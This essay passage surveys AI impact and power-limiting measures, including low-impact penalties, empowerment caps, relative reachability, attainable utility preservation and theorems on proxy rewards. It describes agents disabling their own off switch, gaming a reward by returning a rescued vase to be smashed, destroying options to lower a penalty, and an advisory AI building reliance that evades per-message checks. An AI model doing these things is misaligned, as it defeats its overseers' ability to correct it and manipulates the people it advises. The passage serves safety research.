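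Comparing probabilities keeps most differences in where molecules end up from counting as impact, because nobody can predict where they will go in either world. It does the same for chance effects on large events. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and therefore votes for Alice, who wins by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein count this as low impact because many trivial things could have swung such a close election. But the AI estimates R itself, so an AI that could predict the voter's reaction would have to count the breakfast as high impact. An AI that predicts better would therefore have fewer harmless actions that it could count as low impact.

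KL divergence can't serve as R because the AI is certain to be switched off in the reference world, which makes the divergence infinite, as with the idle references discussed earlier. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several alternatives, which differ in what they count.

One way to define R is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. R is then the largest change in the probability of any complete combination of their values.

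Taken literally, this formula can miss a catastrophe. Suppose one variable records whether a city has been destroyed, which is impossible without the AI and certain with it, and 100 other variables are fair coin tosses in both worlds. Each combination has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in one world and zero in the other, so R is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Total variation is 1, because it compares sets of combinations, but it can also be large when every effect is tiny. It is about 0.68 for the million voters who each became a tenth of a percentage point more likely to vote yes. The largest shift in any single variable would be 1 for the city but only 0.001 for the voters, so that measure would miss the swing in their election unless the vote total was one of the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of their formula, but the choice affects which impacts are missed.

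Another option is to collect many utility functions, including ones close to what people care about, and check that knowing whether the AI was turned on makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. Unlike a measure in bits, this takes the stakes into account, but someone has to supply the utility functions.

An AI that changed nothing important would be useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to allow the intended effect. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random pick replaces its advice if the AI is switched off. The penalty R then compares only worlds in which the chosen stock turned out to be the best. The AI can make that success up to a thousand times more likely, but otherwise the world has to look as it would after a lucky random pick. This resembles a quantilizer, which also favours outcomes that could have happened anyway.

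They also warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch.

### What fades and what lasts

Armstrong and Levinstein's third option is to treat an undetectable effect as no effect. If no trace remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, one could ask how much data about the world 50 years from now an ideal investigator would need to tell whether the AI had ever been turned on.

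The decay results apply directly to this test because a chain of noisy steps limits how well the investigator can tell the two futures apart. By the Telephone Theorem, any evidence that survives indefinitely is in quantities that eventually stop changing. This seems to mean that an impact penalty can ignore details that fade and concentrate on things that last, such as ownership and laws, which would make the list of variables much shorter. This inference is not in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper or in the work on noisy channels.

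Amplifiers limit where this reasoning applies. The sound of a spoken order fades within a second, but if the order launches a missile at a city, the damage lasts for decades. A designer could still leave the sound off the list, provided that the list included the city and the AI could predict what the order would do. But the designer can't assume that an action is harmless because its immediate effects fade, without knowing that nothing will respond to them first. The detail that triggers a response can be as small as the 50-bit password.

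The effects of some harms also fade. A month of severe pain may leave no trace after 50 years, and the murder of a Londoner whom no record mentions would leave none either. Persistence is a good guide to irreversible damage, but a system could pass a test that limits lasting effects and still treat people terribly.

### Capping what a system could do

A cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics hasn't yet changed anything important, but it could now do a lot of damage by accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses this example to motivate penalizing a system's potential influence as well as its actual effects.

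The best-known measure of potential influence is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the agent need not behave in the way that achieves this capacity. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) shows that if the actions fully determine the outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach.

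A cap on an AI's empowerment can limit how often it achieves its goal, averaged over the goals it might have. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the information an outcome carries about an agent's goal can't exceed the agent's empowerment, even with feedback. They study the power of people whom a robot assists, but the same inequality applies to an AI. Suppose an AI has one of 1,024 equally likely goals, no outcome satisfies two of them, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Averaged over the goals, it can succeed at most about 16 percent of the time.

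But like other measures in bits, empowerment doesn't reflect how much an action matters. *Concrete Problems* points out that a button to cut power to a million houses counts as only one bit. An agent has maximum empowerment if someone writes down its every action, even if nobody reads the notes.

Csaky gives further examples of the difference between information and control. An agent may see every hidden fact about its surroundings but have zero empowerment because it cannot affect them. Another may have m bits of empowerment because it can set a display to any of 2ᵐ patterns, yet learn nothing about the world. A third may predict a quantity perfectly because it has just overwritten that quantity with zero. In one of Csaky's test problems, an agent could either learn a 4-bit fact that it needed for its task or control an irrelevant 8-bit setting. Maximizing empowerment led it to choose the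 setting, so it completed the task one time in 16, no better than guessing.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces that a robot could offer a person with four possible goals. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other lets the person achieve whichever goal they have but gives only 3.7 bits. If the user were an AI, a cap of 5 bits would rule out the switches but allow the interface that lets it achieve its goal.

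They also describe an interface that offers two goals and delivers the chosen one 90 percent of the time and neither the rest of the time. If someone swaps the wires so that each choice delivers the other goal, the success rate falls to zero, but the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about the chosen goal. No measure that ignores which outcome matches which choice can detect the swap.

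### The disaster that carries no information

An agent can even have zero empowerment and do total harm. Suppose that running a certain agent overheats a faulty server and burns down the building, whatever the agent does. The outcome Y is always "fire", so its entropy is zero before anyone learns the agent's action A and zero afterwards:

I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) = 0 − 0 = 0

This holds for every way of choosing actions, so the capacity is zero and the agent would satisfy even the strictest cap on empowerment. Csaky makes the underlying point that an agent has little empowerment if all its actions lead to the same state.

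A similar failure occurs when an agent could leave the building alone but always burns it down. The agent has one bit of capacity, but its choices never vary, so they share no information with the outcome. A penalty on the information it actually transmits would therefore be zero.

A comparison with a world without the agent detects both cases. If the building would have burned down with probability one in a million without the agent, the total variation is 0.999999 and the KL divergence is about 20 bits.

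Penalizing empowerment can encourage destruction. An agent with 1,024 reachable outcomes could cut its empowerment from 10 bits to zero by starting a fire that left only one outcome reachable. *Concrete Problems* gives a milder example, in which an agent destroys a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

The comparison with no agent measures change, whether good or bad. If a fire were certain without the agent and the agent always prevented it, the total variation would also be 1. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses such baselines to measure impact rather than performance.

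A small change at each step can also add up to a large one. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines an advisory AI's power as the greatest total variation distance it can create between a person's behaviour with and without the AI. Suppose the person can gain between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, so they can gain at most 100 in total. If the AI shifts their behaviour by at most 0.01 at each step, the general bound on their loss is 0.01/(1 − 0.99)² = 100, which is the most they could lose anyway.

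Reliance can grow as well. In Oberman's model, the share ε of decisions in which the person follows the advice changes by

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η measures how much each message builds reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades; they are unrelated to the contraction coefficient and error rate above. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, someone who initially follows the advice 1 percent of the time will follow it about 80 percent of the time after 50 rounds. The AI can build this reliance by recommending what the person would have done anyway, so a check on how far each message changes behaviour would not detect it. In one of Oberman's examples, the AI that earns the most reward cultivates reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15.

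### Counting lost options

Some impact measures compare what an agent could still achieve after acting with what it could have achieved otherwise. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces one called relative reachability. It compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from the current state and from a baseline state. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, with gains counted as zero.

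Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty is the average change, up or down, in how much of each reward the agent could obtain. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents behaved conservatively and still did their tasks even when the auxiliary rewards were randomly generated. A large disruption tends to affect how well an agent can pursue many goals, so the designer may not need to know which goal is right.

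A room with 100 vases shows how the measures differ. Suppose the agent can break vases but can't repair them, and nothing else in the room matters. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Each vase has its own auxiliary reward, worth 1 if that vase stays intact.

| Vases broken | Baseline state out of reach (1 = yes) | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty | Empowerment lost |
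|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 10 bits |
| 100 | 1 | practically 1 | 1 | 100 bits |

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to improve on the measure in the second column, which gives the same value for one broken vase as for a hundred. In this room, relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from two but hardly distinguishes ten from a hundred. Attainable utility grows steadily with the number broken, but only because the rewards match the vases.

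Penalizing a fall in empowerment is an alternative, since the loss of empowerment also grows steadily, but Krakovna and colleagues explain that this penalty could miss some losses. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi. If the agent destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place, it might be able to reach just as many states as before, so its empowerment wouldn't change. Relative reachability would count the loss because it measures each state separately.

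The baseline matters as much as the measure. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, agents with either option-based penalty took the sushi off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating it is irreversible. Comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start fixed this. But with that baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

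Their solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment and follow both branches into the future to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, both measures did well in all three main test environments. These were small grid worlds, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

However, this baseline would give no penalty for the burning building if the fire also starts when the agent does nothing, because the building burns down in both branches. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off, which would rule this case out, but a real system's idle action may not meet that definition. They give a similar example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

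In another experiment, agents could disable their own off switch. When their impact was measured against doing nothing from the start, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for either gaining or losing options left it alone. Penalizing gains therefore discourages an agent from acquiring power, but it can also prevent useful improvements.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that this research has mostly considered objects, such as broken vases, and studies how helping one person can reduce a bystander's influence. An agent that measures only its own options could miss that loss. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's strength during use, which gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits.

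### Whether limiting capability limits harm

All of these proposals need a penalty of the right strength. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large penalty weight μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove two theorems relevant to when information-theoretic bounds limit an AI system's impact. In their model, an agent that knows its environment perfectly maximizes a proxy reward, which is the designer's imperfect description of what they want. The reward depends only on outcomes. In the cases they have in mind, skilled pursuit of a random goal is catastrophic, while random behaviour is safe; a robot with an untrained neural network, for example,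 just falls over.

Their first theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain for the agent to perform at or above a safety threshold V:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V‖v)

D(V‖v) is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities V and v. The number v is the average performance of an agent with the best proxy that contains no information about the true reward, plus half a standard deviation. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome.

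If V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is small for a modern training dataset. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, but their estimate depends on values of p and v that nobody has measured.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one ruined city is bad reveals nothing about another. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Real preferences have much more structure than this. The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it.

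The other theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimization. The agent now maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence of its behaviour from a base policy. This base policy picks at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment or the true reward. If some of those policies may turn out better than others, then for any positive limit on the proxy's information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some value of λ let the agent outperform the base policy on average.

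Limiting capability can therefore limit harm in this model, but mainly because the base policy is already safe. The guarantee also covers only the average true reward, and each reward lies between −1 and 1. A 1 percent chance of the worst outcome can lower that average by at most 0.02, which slightly better results the rest of the time could offset. If the worst outcome had a reward of −1,000, the same 1 percent chance could outweigh every benefit.

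Goldilocks' Law shows that a useful setting exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find that setting or determine how wide the safe range is. So it doesn't remove Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that someone adjusting the setting could go past the safe range in a single step.
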